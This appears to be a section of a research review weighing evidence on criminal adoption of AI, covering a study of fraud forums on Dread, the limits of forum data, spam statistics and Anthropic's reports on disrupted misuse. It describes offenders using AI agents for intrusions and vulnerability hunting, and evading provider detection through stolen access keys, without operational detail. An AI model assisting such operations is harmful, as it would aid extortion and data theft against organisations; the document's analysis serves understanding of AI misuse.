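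### Fraud discussions on Dread

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period but only one forum, Dread, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and reachable only through the anonymity network Tor. The researchers collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments made in nine of its communities between February 2018 and January 2026. They searched these for 32 AI-related expressions and sorted the communities by the part each plays in a fraud.

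| Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering the money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

There were 83 AI mentions in the 58 months before ChatGPT's release and 1,019 afterwards. Sundriyal and colleagues calculate that the monthly rate rose 20-fold, from 1.4 to 29.1. However, they divide the later mentions by 35 months, although December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months. Dividing by 38 gives a rise of about 19-fold.

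Part of that rise was inevitable because the search terms include "ChatGPT", a name nobody could have used before the product existed. Without the 375 matches for that name, the rise is still nearly 12-fold. This shows that people started talking about AI much more, but the figure is too uncertain to measure adoption, because other product names on the list are also new and the forum's total activity varied greatly from month to month.

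The concentration in hacking discussions is better evidence. The communities about banks and laundering had only eight AI mentions between them. Their small size doesn't explain this, because at the rate found in the communities about fraud methods, they would have had about 30.

AI also seems to have reached these communities late. The first mention came 18 months after ChatGPT's release in the community about banks, and 27 months after it in the one about laundering. The 18-month delay could easily be chance, because the banks community had only three mentions in 38 months. If mentions were equally likely at any time, a delay at least that long would have a probability of about 15%. For the laundering community, the probability is about 0.2%, but this treats its five mentions as independent, and they could all have come from one or two conversations.

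The pattern is what we would expect if people were experimenting with AI but had not yet adopted it for carrying out frauds. Sundriyal and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether AI has little to offer at those stages, adoption is slow, or offenders use it without discussing it.

### What forum discussions can miss

Successful offenders have good reasons to keep quiet, since publicity attracts competitors and the police. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had worked well, somebody would have started selling tools and guides, as happened with earlier criminal innovations. Their argument is reasonable for methods with a mass market. But they also found that discussion of writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined, which they interpret as a sign that the methods had matured. A shortage of threads can therefore mean either that a method failed or that it became routine,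 and telling which requires a separate measure of use.

Spam provides one such measure. AI wrote at least half of the spam that Barracuda's filters caught in April 2025. Yet Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, judged that offenders were still showing "experimental curiosity" in the first half of that year. Both findings can be right, because rewording an email takes no criminal expertise. But anyone who relied on the forums would have greatly underestimated spammers' use of AI.

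Another weakness of the Cambridge study is that it covered only forums that anyone can join. Dupont and colleagues' study does help with this, because they worked with a security company that also had access to forums requiring an invitation or strict vetting. From 12,707 threads they selected 163 conversations on 21 forums, from January to July 2025. Members of these forums still disagreed about whether AI was useful, and many of the products made for criminals were poor or were scams. Of 27 such products, 21 came up only once or twice.

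Dupont and colleagues also left out discussions of sexual imagery, the kind of abuse with the strongest evidence of an AI effect. Some posters were probably undercover analysts, and the conversations they studied ended before coding agents spread widely on the forums in 2026.

Organised scam centres and government hackers are largely absent from all these studies. A centre that employs hundreds of people can train them itself, so it doesn't need to ask strangers for advice. A large part of the money from online crime probably goes to groups that the forums don't cover. About 1.3 million forum members would have to work all year at $300 a week to make as much as Americans reported losing to online crime in 2025, although some members earn far more than that.

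The Cambridge study also has no baseline from before ChatGPT. Its search found 808,526 threads, and the researchers discarded the 88% that began before November 2022. Those threads could have shown whether interest in automation was already growing, though they would have needed careful filtering because the search terms included words like "model", which offenders use in many other senses.

### Professional users in AI companies' reports

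AI companies can see how people use their products, including people who never post on a forum. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that AI was lowering the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes one of Anthropic's cases, an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment. One suspected affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another operation, whose members included two Chinese university students, used AI to search for unknown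 flaws in security products around the clock. One search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

The forum studies contain nothing comparable to Anthropic's cases. Hughes and colleagues say there was no empirical evidence by mid-2026 of major structural disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime. That may be true of the forums, but Anthropic's cases make it doubtful for cybercrime in general.

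Anthropic concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed teams and individuals. The cases are better evidence that AI replaces labour than that it replaces skill. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale, and one of the students had been an intern at a security company. The case of a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media organisations alone is harder to judge, because nobody knows what that person could have done without AI.

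The forum studies and Anthropic's report are compatible if AI mainly lets skilled people do the work of a team. Attacks could then rise sharply without an influx of newcomers. If 100 skilled attackers each went from two intrusions a month to ten, the total would rise from 200 to 1,000. The lack of successful novices on forums is therefore evidence against a break caused by newcomers, but not against one caused by skilled attackers doing more.

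Anthropic's cases can't show how common this is. The company says they are the most notable and novel activity it found and "aren't typical misuse". It also has a commercial interest in appearing capable and vigilant. The 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 are a broader sample. Of these, 67.3% used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

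That percentage describes only the accounts Anthropic caught, which may differ from those it missed, just as filtered spam differs from spam that gets through. Phishing emails look much like ordinary business letters, so Anthropic may miss a larger share of phishers than of malware writers. If so, malware makes up a smaller share of misuse than of bans.

Anthropic also misses offenders who use other companies' models or run a model on their own computers. Other offenders use stolen access, so their activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys.

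Trade in stolen access to AI services is one of the clearer changes in how offenders make money. Anthropic describes criminal groups whose sole aim is to steal it. On a forum that Dupont and colleagues studied, one seller asked $80 for accounts with a Google AI subscription that normally cost $250 a month. The trade shows that there is demand, but some of the buyers are ordinary users who want a discount or live in countries where the companies don't offer their services.

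Companies could use their records to measure adoption properly if they ran the same detector on a random sample of accounts from every month, had people check what it flagged, and published the share of accounts that were misused. Such a series from Anthropic could show whether misuse was already climbing before the rise in attacks that Britain and Japan reported in autumn 2026.
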